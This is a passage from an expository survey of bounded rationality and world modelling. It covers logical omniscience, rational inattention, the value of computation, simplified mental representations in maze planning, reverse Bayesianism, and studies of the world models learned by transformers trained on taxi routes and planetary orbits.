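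*Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) raises a related objection to access tables. Suppose a student knows that the sentences "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off" are true, and in the same fragment (the same row of the table) also knows the general rule for combining such sentences. In every world that the fragment leaves open, both sentences are true and the rule holds, so "the match is off" is also true, and the student therefore knows that it is.

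The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the student must know everything that follows from the premises by the rules in that fragment, however long the proof. Fragmentation can explain why someone misses a conclusion when the premises are in different fragments, but not why a mathematician with all the axioms on one sheet of paper still can't see what they imply.

A defender could say that no fragment ever contains two premises and a rule together. Bjerring and Tang answer that people would then fail at even the simplest inferences. The defender could also say that the student might know the general rule without recognising that it applies to these sentences. But the student understands both sentences, so it's unclear what would prevent them from recognising that the rule applies.

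Elga and Rayo could better reply that the student isn't attending to the conclusion. Their model requires the rule to hold only for sentences that the agent is attending to, so a long proof can lead beyond what the agent knows. But this reply works only if no fragment contains the rule in its general form, and Bjerring and Tang point out that first-year logic students learn the general form. They also think it strange that someone could attend to every part of a slightly longer sentence, and to the rule that generates it, without attending to the sentence.

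### Retrieval, format and time

In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz considers fragment models more promising than impossible worlds but still a "crude simplification". His example is a chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knows what each piece can do and would learn nothing new from an explanation of the checkmate. Schwarz argues that people in such cases can usually combine two or three of the relevant facts, but not seven or eight. Dividing the facts between fragments doesn't explain why the number of facts matters.

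Schwarz suspects that the underlying problem is retrieval. The mind stores information in many formats, and the agent has to find what it needs and convert it into a form it can act on. This may fail because the conversion is too hard or the information is poorly indexed. He isn't sure that any simple, general theory can cover all these failures.

Chess also raises a problem for Yalcin's suggestion that people overlook consequences because partitions with many cells are demanding to represent. In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal calculate that specifying a chess position takes about 133 bits, while saying whether there is a forced checkmate takes only one. Yet a competent player can easily take in the position and may still run out of time before answering the one-bit question.

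They propose that believing something means having a method that leads the agent to act on it in time, under normal circumstances. Chip can have a method that quickly produces "107" when someone asks for his code, without having one that quickly tells him whether 107 is prime. He may also forget the code when he is stressed or loud music is playing, and still believe it is 107, just as a match is flammable even though it won't light without oxygen.

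This proposal allows for more kinds of failure than Hoek's, but it depends on which circumstances count as normal for each belief. If we could choose those circumstances freely, the proposal would fit any behaviour, as would an access table with too many rows. Kipper and colleagues reply that we routinely explain what happens to things by their fragility or flammability without being able to list every condition involved.

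## Choosing what to model when thinking is costly

A chess player who runs out of time before finding a checkmate may still have reasoned well, because looking longer at this move would have left less time for the next one. An agent with unlimited time and memory could make every distinction that might improve its choice, but an agent with limited resources should make a distinction only if the improvement justifies the observation and calculation required.

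The economist Herbert Simon called the study of choice under such limits *bounded rationality*. He thought that people *satisfice*, meaning that they look for a good enough option instead of the best one. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, quoted in *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022), Simon described two ways to satisfice. An agent can find the best solution for a simplified world, or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. A farmer who considers only "frost" and "no frost", and then maximises expected utility, is doing the first.

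Many later theories treat bounded rationality as making the best possible use of limited resources. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, objects that researchers who take this approach usually assume that people approximate the ideal statistical answer, and that this assumption needlessly narrows the range of models the researchers consider.

### Putting a price on information

In *rational inattention*, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims proposed, the agent can learn whatever it likes about the world, as precisely as it likes, but pays a price λ for each unit of information. It chooses what to learn and how to act so as to maximise:

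expected utility − λ × information used

The information used is the average amount by which the agent's observations reduce its uncertainty about the world, measured as entropy. The usual unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) credits the formula for the agent's choices to a 2015 paper by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay. In world *w*, the agent chooses act *a* with probability:

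P(*a* in *w*) = P(*a*) × exp(U(*a*, *w*)/λ) / [sum over all acts *b* of P(*b*) × exp(U(*b*, *w*)/λ)]

Here exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. P(*a*) is how often the agent chooses *a*, averaged across worlds, and the agent optimizes these averages too. It mostly follows them when information is hard to get, and mostly does what suits the world it is in when information is easy to get.

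Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing which of two equally likely worlds it is in. It makes each guess half the time overall, so the P terms cancel and it is right with probability exp(1/λ)/(exp(1/λ) + 1). If λ = 1, meaning each nat of information subtracts 1 from the reward, this probability is 73%. The agent uses 0.11 nats, for a net reward of 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62. Becoming certain would take 0.69 nats and leave only 0.31, less than the 0.5 it would get by guessing blindly.

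Now suppose one world is nine times as likely as the other.

| Price per nat | Right at even odds | Right at odds of 9 to 1 | Guesses the less likely world, at odds of 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 90% | Never |
| 0.5 | 88% | 90% | Never |
| 0.4 | 92% | 92% | 3% of the time |
| 0.25 | 98% | 98% | 9% of the time |

When the penalty on information is 0.5, an agent should learn only until it is 88% sure which world it is in. An agent facing odds of 9 to 1 is already 90% sure, so it learns nothing and always guesses the more likely world. It starts learning only when the penalty falls below 1/ln 9, or about 0.46.

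If a correct guess is worth 3 instead of 1, this limit is three times as high, at about 1.37. Suppose an agent faces two unrelated questions, both with odds of 9 to 1, and gives up 1 unit of payoff per nat of information. If a correct answer is worth 1 on the first question and 3 on the second, the agent ignores the first completely and gets the second right 95% of the time. Its world model leaves some distinctions out entirely instead of representing all of them equally imprecisely.

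The agent can also drop acts. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) points out that the best P(*a*) may be zero for some acts, in which case the agent doesn't choose them in any world. Dropping them can make further distinctions unnecessary, as removing a dominated act can.

Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, assumes that telling the options apart also takes effort. If this is hard, the agent's choices shift towards the most common characteristics, much as a hurried shopper may buy the brand that fills most of the shelf.

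The theory's predictions depend on how it measures the effort of learning. If it uses entropy, facts with the same probabilities all take the same effort to learn, even though a farmer can check the sky from the kitchen window but has to walk to the far field to check the soil. The theory can also apply to agents that don't decide in advance everything they will learn. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) describes results showing that some agents who gather evidence gradually, and stop when they have enough, make exactly the same choices as a rationally inattentive agent would under a suitable measure of effort.

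### When to stop thinking

Thinking can also be costly when the agent has all the information it needs. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald addressed this problem in 1991 with the *value of computation*. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs a computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of that computation and any that follow. The agent should keep thinking as long as some computation has a positive value, and then choose the act that looks best.

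The value of computation resembles the value of information, except that the agent learns from its own reasoning instead of from the world. When Watson was considering a bet on a complicated sentence, thinking about the sentence was worth up to £4.50. He should think about it if the time that takes is worth £1 to him, but not if it is worth £5.

Suppose a driver can choose between a main road, which takes 60 minutes, and a back road over two bridges. The back road takes 40 minutes if both bridges are open and 90 if either is closed. Each bridge is open with probability 0.5, independently of the other, so the back road takes 77.5 minutes on average. The driver has seen notices about both bridges, but recalling each one takes a minute of thought.

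Remembering only one notice can't change the choice, because even if that bridge is open, the back road still takes an average of 65 minutes. But the driver could try to remember the first notice, and then the second if the first bridge is open. Both are open a quarter of the time, which saves the driver 20 minutes, so this plan saves an average of 5 minutes and takes an average of 1.5 minutes of thought. Thinking about the first bridge is therefore worth a net 3.5 minutes.

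To calculate this, the driver had to choose what to think about next. *Learning to select computations* describes this choice as a Markov decision process whose states are the agent's beliefs and whose actions are computations. Solving it exactly is usually intractable and can be much harder than solving the original problem.

Agents therefore need approximations. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes a short-sighted one, which values each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. With this approximation, the driver wouldn't think about either bridge. Even so, *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that short-sighted methods have outperformed planners that don't choose their computations.

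### Choosing a simpler environment to learn

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to decide how much of it to learn. In a common Bayesian method, the agent picks a model at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that model for one *episode*, a fixed number of steps. It then updates its beliefs and picks again. Arumugam and Van Roy object that this agent never stops trying to identify the true environment, even when the remaining details matter little.

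In one example, each action affects many separate tasks at once. The maximum reward is 1 for the first task, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. If there are 1,000 tasks, the first 100 account for 69% of the maximum total reward, so an agent with limited time should learn those first.

Arumugam and Van Roy describe the rewards from the later tasks as negligible. Each reward is small, but the last 900 tasks together could provide 31% of the total reward. An agent that ignores many small distinctions therefore needs to consider their combined effect.

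In their method, the agent has a tolerance *D* for errors in its model. Before each episode, it works out which simplified version of the environment would take the least information to learn while keeping the average error within *D*. They measure this error with the calculations that define value equivalence, by squaring the largest difference between the results in the simplified environment and in the true one. The agent then acts on the simplified version. They prove that over *K* episodes of *H* steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1:

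expected regret ≤ √(Γ × *K* × *R*(*D*)) + 2*KH*√*D*

*R*(*D*) is the least information that a model within the tolerance requires, given the agent's initial beliefs. Γ limits how much regret the agent incurs relative to the information it gains. The first term covers the regret from learning the simplified environment, and its average per episode shrinks as the agent gains experience. The second term covers the regret from simplifying. Its average does not shrink, and with ten steps per episode and *D* at 0.0001, it is 0.2 per episode, out of a possible total reward of 10.

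An agent designer can also start from how much information the agent can hold. *D* is then the smallest error possible with that much information, and the same formula bounds the regret.

The proof assumes that Γ has a fixed upper limit, which Arumugam and Van Roy leave for later work to establish. They also say using the method in large, complex environments is an open problem. One obstacle is that the agent calculates its simplified model from its beliefs about the full environment. The method therefore reduces how much the agent has to learn from experience, but not how much it has to calculate.

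### How people simplify a maze

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether people simplify problems in a similar way. They call a simplified version of a task a *construal*, and score it by:

value of representation = utility of the resulting plan − number of causes and effects included

The utility is what the person gets by following the plan in the real task. In one of the paper's examples, someone moving a coffee table across a living room leaves the couch out of their construal. The plan works in their head, but when they carry it out, they back into the couch.

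In the experiments, people moved a dot through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had fixed walls in the centre and seven obstacles whose positions changed from maze to maze. The model scores a construal by subtracting one point for each step taken and one for each obstacle included, so an obstacle is worth including if doing so saves more than one step. Ho and colleagues considered all 128 combinations of the seven obstacles, found the best plan for each, and tested that plan in the full maze. They used the scores to predict how likely people were to represent each obstacle.

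| Experiment | People | What Ho and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles stay visible | 161 | How aware people said they had been of each obstacle |
| Obstacles vanish after the first move | 162 | The same |
| Some relevant obstacles are far from the best route | 156 | Awareness for half the people, memory of positions for the other half |
| People reveal obstacles with a mouse, first mazes | 167 | Which obstacles they looked at, and for how long |
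| People reveal obstacles with a mouse, mazes with distant relevant obstacles | 179 | The same |

The model predicted people's responses on every measure. A version fitted to the data, which allows people to change their construal as they plan, explained 30% to 87% of the variation in average response across obstacles.

People might remember relevant obstacles just because they had looked at or moved past them. Ho and colleagues therefore showed the mazes to other people for the same length of time, but asked them to watch for a red dot instead of planning a route. Another group followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's route. The model still helped explain the planners' responses after the researchers accounted for what these groups remembered, and also when they included ten other explanations, such as an obstacle's distance from the goal.

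Later experiments suggest that people also adjust how much detail they observe. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), 70 people experimented with flasks to learn about cause and effect, and chose at each step whether to observe the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Medium detail was enough for the task. People chose it 43% of the time, compared with 38% for fine and 19% for coarse, and chose it more often as they went on.

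*Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) warns against concluding from such results that people can't form richer representations. Someone who only has to name the most common colour in a display may ignore the others because they don't matter to the task. To find out whether people can represent all the colours, researchers need a task that requires it. The paper reports three experiments in which such information became increasingly necessary.

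*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses the maze model in reverse, inferring from a person's behavior what they tend to overlook, such as ice. This is another way to learn about an agent's world model from its choices, but it assumes that the person simplifies tasks in roughly the way the maze model describes.

### How can an agent know what to ignore?

To score a construal exactly, Ho and colleagues had to test its plan in the full maze. If people did the same, they would have to represent every obstacle to decide which ones to leave out. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that this would take more work than planning with all the obstacles from the start. The number of possible combinations grows from 128 with seven obstacles to over a billion with 30. Calculating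 which combinations are worth considering raises the same kind of problem again, which is why this is known as a regress.

Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, discuss the same difficulty for causal knowledge in general. They ask how a reasoner can choose a small part of its causal knowledge to use, balancing the accuracy of its predictions against the computation they require.

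Ho and colleagues avoid the objection by claiming only that people's construals are close to the best ones, and they leave open how people find them. A complete theory has to explain this by describing a way of simplifying that an agent can use without first checking that it is the best.

One such method is *habit*. Someone crossing their home town can recall a few useful landmarks without considering every street, because they have made similar journeys before. Walsh and colleagues similarly suggest learning from small problems what to ignore in larger ones. Both approaches assume that new problems resemble old ones, and that the agent, its teachers or its ancestors have already done the work of learning what matters. Chen and colleagues object that habits don't transfer easily to unfamiliar tasks.

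An agent could also use an easily computed proxy for relevance, such as how close something is to other things that matter. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (2026), da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues found that people do something like this. They reanalysed two of the maze experiments and tested 35 more people in person. People who were aware of one obstacle also tended to be aware of its neighbours, even after the researchers accounted for how relevant each one was. Averaging each obstacle's predicted relevance with that of others within three squares improved the model's fit in all three sets of data.

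A proxy is useful only if it usually coincides with relevance. People's awareness was closer to the ideal when most of the relevant obstacles were on the same side of the maze, left or right, and they solved those mazes faster. When relevant obstacles were scattered, people noticed more of the irrelevant ones.

The proxy can be much more sophisticated than distance. Wong and colleagues' system uses a language model to judge which variables are relevant. This assumes that the model has learned from its training what tends to matter in situations like the one described. If the model leaves out an important variable, the program it writes can't detect the omission by reasoning about the others.

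### Building the model step by step

Chen and colleagues propose that people build a construal while they plan. Their "Just-in-Time" model starts with almost no obstacles, finds a route to the goal and simulates following it. Before each step, it checks the real maze for an obstacle in the way. If there is one, the model adds it to memory and finds a new route from there. It may also forget obstacles it hasn't needed for a while.

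A simple case shows how this can avoid the regress. Suppose three roads lead to market, 10, 12 and 15 miles long, and fallen trees may have blocked any of them. A farmer who wants the shortest open route should ask about the 10-mile road first. If it is clear, the farmer doesn't need to know whether the other two are blocked, because they are longer even if they are open.

This works because the farmer's map can only make routes look better than they are, and checking the route that looks best reveals any error that matters. If the map might also be missing a shortcut, the farmer can't be sure that the 10-mile road is the best route, even after finding it clear. Chen and colleagues' model doesn't guarantee the shortest route either, because its planner is partly random and it never goes back to the start to replan.

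They compared their model with Ho and colleagues' on the original maze data. In the two experiments where people revealed obstacles with a mouse, their model's predictions correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with what people looked at, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the older model. In a memory experiment, the two models' correlations were almost equal, at 0.95 and 0.93.

A new experiment separated the two models more clearly. People predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling past a set of bumpers, and then had to remember where the bumpers were. Some bumpers were certain to deflect the ball but made no difference to which bucket it landed in. Others made a large difference, but the ball had only about an even chance of hitting them. People were better at remembering the bumpers the ball was sure to hit, whereas Ho and colleagues' model predicts that they should remember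 the ones that affect the answer. The step-by-step model's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with people's memory, compared with −0.65 for Ho and colleagues' model.

People's models can therefore include details that don't affect their decision, because people come across those details while working out what will happen. Including them isn't necessarily wasteful, since finding out that a bumper makes no difference would take extra work. When Chen and colleagues compared planning methods on 40 random mazes, the step-by-step method gave the best balance of route length, memory and computation for most of the weights they tried. However, when memory was penalized lightly and computation heavily, including every obstacle from the start worked better.

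The step-by-step method depends on the next step being easy to check. In both tasks, objects affected each other only when they were close together, nothing moved unexpectedly, and the whole scene stayed in view. A farmer deciding what to plant can't predict next summer's rainfall this way. The method also requires knowing which object to start with. Chen and colleagues told people which ball or dot to follow, and note that people can miss a relevant moving object if nobody has pointed it out.

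## When the goal, the environment or the list of possibilities changes

An agent that models only what its present decisions require saves effort, but it may later need a distinction it dropped. Whether an unused distinction is worth keeping depends on how likely the agent is to need it and how hard it would be to recover.

### The value of a distinction with no present use

A farmer who owns only good covers can ignore whether frosts are calm or windy. But suppose there is a 10% chance that a dealer will offer the farmer a fan next year. As before, the fan costs 4 a night to run and works only in calm frosts, and frost has a probability of 0.4. The farmer would have to choose either the fan or the covers for the whole 50-night season. Either all frosts come on calm nights or half come on windy ones, and the farmer thinks these equally likely. A diary of this year's frosts would show which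 is true.

| Expected utility per night | All frosts calm | Half of frosts windy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the covers | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Always use the fan | −4 | −14 | −9 |
| Use whichever the diary favours | −4 | −10 | −7 |

If the dealer comes, the diary improves the average from −9 to −7, which is worth 100 over the season. The dealer has a 10% chance of coming, so the farmer should keep the diary if it costs less than 10.

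The diary is worth less if the farmer could get the same information later. If a weather station would sell last year's wind records for 30, the farmer could wait for the dealer and then buy them, so the diary is worth only 3. In general, an unused distinction is worth keeping if:

cost of keeping it < chance of needing it × (loss without it, or cost of recovering it later, whichever is smaller)

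Sometimes nobody can recover the distinction. A farmer who recorded only the number of frosts can't go back and check the wind.

### Splitting old possibilities and adding new ones

The farmer can do this calculation only after thinking of the fan. An agent undergoes *awareness growth* when it starts to consider a possibility or distinction it had been missing. This can split a possibility the agent already had, as when a farmer starts to distinguish light frosts from hard ones, or add a new one, such as hail.

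Splitting frost raises the question of how to divide its probability between light and hard frosts. Adding hail raises the question of where its probability should come from. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø answered this in 2013 with a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, which keeps the odds between old possibilities fixed. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes it as:

new P(*E*) / new P(*F*) = old P(*E*) / old P(*F*), for any old possibilities *E* and *F*

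Suppose the farmer gives frost a probability of 0.15 and a harmless night 0.85, so leaves the crop uncovered. The farmer then thinks of hail and gives it a probability of 0.1. The rule scales the other two probabilities down by a tenth, so frost falls to 0.135 and a harmless night to 0.765. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it adds a possibility and scales down the rest, the reverse of ordinary Bayesian updating. If the farmer later rules out hail, ordinary updating returns frost to 0.15.

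If hail would also do 50 units of damage and the covers protect against it, leaving the crop uncovered now has an expected utility of −0.235 × 50 = −11.75, so the farmer should cover it. But this depends on the 0.1 probability of hail, which the rule doesn't supply. If the farmer gave hail a probability below about 0.06, leaving the crop uncovered would still be better.

An agent can also reserve some probability in advance for whatever it hasn't thought of. *Unforeseen Evidence* describes a catch-all event for what the agent doesn't yet understand. Each discovery then splits the catch-all and takes some of its probability, instead of adding a possibility from outside the list. A farmer who had reserved 0.1 could give some of it to hail without changing the probability of frost. Payoffs are harder to assign, because the farmer can't say how much damage an unimagined event would do, or whether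 covers would prevent it.

*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies reverse Bayesianism to an agent that samples objects and sometimes meets a new kind. If a farmer judges from a trap's catches that aphids are twice as likely as beetles, catching the first moth should not change that ratio. The paper notes that Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to agents who expect to discover things they are unaware of.

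### Do the old odds always stay the same?

The philosopher Anna Mahtani gives a counterexample. You are staying in a flat where Bob, a tenant, lives with his landlord. Someone is singing in the shower, and you think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" each have probability 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If both statements keep their old odds against "the landlord is singing", they must still be equally probable, which leaves no probability that the other tenant is singing.

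One reply is that the rule applies to sets of old worlds rather than to sentences. The worlds where Bob sings are the same as before, so they keep their odds against the worlds where the landlord sings. "A tenant is singing" now also covers some new worlds, so its odds may change. This answers the objection, but the agent must then work out which of its sentences now cover new worlds. Before thinking of hail, a farmer might have treated "there is frost" and "the weather damages the crop" as equivalent. Afterwards, only "there is frost" should keep its odds against a harmless night, because hail can also damage the crop.

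Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson describe a harder case. Your partner tells you they have to work late, but you then see them entering your best friend's house, and you suspect an affair. Someone then suggests that the two are planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely relative to mere friendship, although you had considered both from the start.

Suppose the farmer gives frost a probability of 0.1, and thinks the frost alarm always sounds before a frost and on only 1% of other nights. When it sounds, the probability of frost rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.92. The farmer then realises that the alarm may be stuck, which would make it sound every night, and gives this a prior probability of 0.5. The probability of frost falls to about 0.18, so considering a new possibility has greatly changed the odds between two old ones, frost and no frost.

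A defender of reverse Bayesianism can reply that the odds *before* the alarm sounded are still 1 to 9. The new possibility changes how strongly the alarm supports frost, so the farmer has to redo the update from the beginning. *Unforeseen Evidence* develops a more general rule that combines an expansion of awareness with ordinary conditioning on evidence. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) proposes a model that departs from reverse Bayesianism. It also points out that telling people something can expand their awareness as well as inform them.

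Steele and Stefánsson conclude that rationality doesn't require any general rule of this kind. The defender's reply does preserve the rule for starting probabilities, but it requires the agent to redo the update. An agent that has stored only its current probabilities, and not the evidence behind them, can't do that. Old evidence may therefore also be worth keeping when it has no present use.

### Savage's theorem with changing awareness

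Savage proved that an agent whose preferences obey his axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Dietrich extends this to agents whose awareness changes. If their preferences obey six axioms, they maximise expected utility at each level of awareness, and three rules connect the levels:

- The utilities of unaffected outcomes may change only by adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number.
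- The probabilities of unaffected events all change by the same factor, much as in reverse Bayesianism.
- Enough probabilities never change at all. Dietrich interprets these as objective risks.

If awareness never changes, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

In Karni and Vierø's theory, an agent revises only its probabilities, while Dietrich finds that it may have to revise its utilities too. After learning about hail, the farmer could change the utilities −50, −10 and 0 to −100, −20 and 0, but not to −50, −30 and 0. The farmer would therefore still cover the crop against frost alone when the probability of frost is above 0.2.

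These rules barely constrain the things that the new awareness does affect. If the farmer splits "the crop survives" into good and bad years for selling it, the old utility of survival doesn't limit the utilities of the two new outcomes. Splitting frost into light and hard frosts can even change the total probability the farmer gives to frost, as long as events that aren't split keep their relative probabilities. An agent can also follow all three rules and still have inaccurate beliefs about hail.

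### When a partial view is good enough

An agent that hasn't thought of everything may still make the right choice. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give conditions that guarantee this. Let U₁ be the utility from the matters the agent has considered, and U₂ the utility from everything else, including decisions it doesn't know it will face. Total utility must have the form:

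U = U₁ + U₂ + *k* × U₁ × U₂

Here *k* is a constant, and 1 + *k*U₁ and 1 + *k*U₂ must always be positive. If *k* is zero, the utilities add up, and the agent can ignore everything else. Otherwise, it can do so only if the events it has considered are independent of those it hasn't.

To see why independence matters, suppose a cautious farmer's utility is 1 − exp(−*m*/100), where *m* is the money gained, with losses counted as negative. This satisfies the formula with *k* = −1. Frost has a probability of 0.15, and the farmer hasn't considered that a water pipe may burst, which would also cost 50. The table shows the average of exp(−*m*/100), so the better choice in each row is the one with the lower number.

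| | Cover the crop | Leave it uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the pipe | 1.105 | 1.097 |
| Pipe bursts with probability 0.15, whatever the weather | 1.213 | 1.204 |
| Pipe bursts whenever there is frost | 1.213 | 1.258 |

If the pipe has nothing to do with frost, the farmer is right to leave the crop uncovered without thinking about the pipe. But if frost also bursts the pipe, the farmer should cover the crop to avoid two large losses on the same night. A farmer who cared only about the average amount of money would leave the crop uncovered in all three cases.

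Grant and Quiggin also show that if the conditions hold each time the agent's awareness grows, its choices will be *sequentially consistent*. This means the agent would still approve of its earlier decisions if it looked back on them with its wider awareness but ignored information that arrived later.

Hail doesn't meet the conditions, because it damages the same crop as frost. And an agent can't check the conditions for something it hasn't thought of. They are more useful to an outside adviser, or to an agent deciding whether to ignore something it already knows about.

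### Taxi routes and street maps

Experiments on trained AI models show that success at one task can hide gaps that matter for another. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. They wrote each taxi ride as a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions, and trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks through the city.

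Nearly 100% of the models' predicted turns were legal, and the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would choose a legal next move in more than 99% of positions.

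They therefore tested whether each model allowed the same continuations after two routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. They also added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

| Training data | Score for treating equivalent routes alike (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
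| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Training a model only on efficient routes gives it few chances to learn how to work out where it is after a wrong turn. Richens and Everitt prove a related result about the causal knowledge an agent needs when its environment changes.

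Even the random-walk model seemed to have a poor map. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes, some streets pointed in impossible directions or passed over others. A map reconstructed from true routes with random errors added at the same rate was much more accurate, so the model's errors didn't seem to be random.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of the random-walk model and concluded instead that it had an accurate map and used it. From the network's internal activity, they could tell whether the taxi was at a given intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited this activity so that it represented the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then produced the correct last move in more than half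 of the trials.

The model's problem was that it lost track of where it was, mostly on long rides when it was far from the destination, a situation that was rare in its training. It stored intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the correct intersection was weak, others could interfere. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, success in their detour test rose from 63% to 72%. The overlap did less harm than it might have because the model gave similar patterns to intersections with the same legal turns, so confusing two of them didn't make the next turn illegal.

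The same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained with altered lengths. Both models tracked the direction of the destination, which is useful for efficient routes. The original conclusion was therefore too negative about the random-walk model, but it holds for the other two, whose training made the whole map less useful to learn.

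More training also helps. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a model for six passes over the random walks instead of one. With detours at 75% of turns, 85% of its routes were valid. This rose to 95% when they also trained the model to predict either its own next internal state or several turns ahead.

### From orbits to forces

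In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) changed the task instead of the conditions. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where planets would go next, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then *fine-tuned* it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to predict the gravitational force on each planet.

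A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have done this easily, but this model's predictions were poor. The researchers also searched for the formula that best described the forces it predicted in five samples of solar systems. They found a different formula for each sample, and none was close to Newton's law. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the planets' true masses, speeds and positions.

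Models trained on the board game Othello show a similar gap. When researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. The model had kept the distinctions it needed to predict legal moves, which aren't enough to count each player's discs. A model that succeeds on one family of tasks may therefore lack the distinctions that another family needs.

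Two papers from 2026 question what the orbit model had failed to learn. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and estimated the force from a weighted sum of its internal activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for estimates made directly from the model's inputs. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was only 0.05. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and training on such narrow data weakened the network's information about speed and distance. On this account, the model already had most of the information the new task required but lost it during fine-tuning.

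In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the original design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins without indicating which bins were next to each other. As a result, the model learned only a rough map of space. They trained new models on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions each could see. When a model saw 100 positions, its internal activity revealed the shape of the orbit almost perfectly but accounted for only about 90% of the variation in force. With two positions, it revealed the force almost perfectly and the shape less well.

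They compare the first model to Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the second to Newton, who explained them by forces. The Kepler-like model predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing by predictive accuracy would therefore pick the model with less precise information about force.

A model that has the right information may not use it, either. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that predicted a swinging pendulum's next 400 positions from two images. One repeatedly predicted features of the next image, while the other calculated the pendulum's motion with learned equations. The typical error in the angle was 0.88 radians for the first and 0.22 for the second. Across the paper's experiments, making physical quantities easier to read from a model didn't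 automatically make its long forecasts more reliable.
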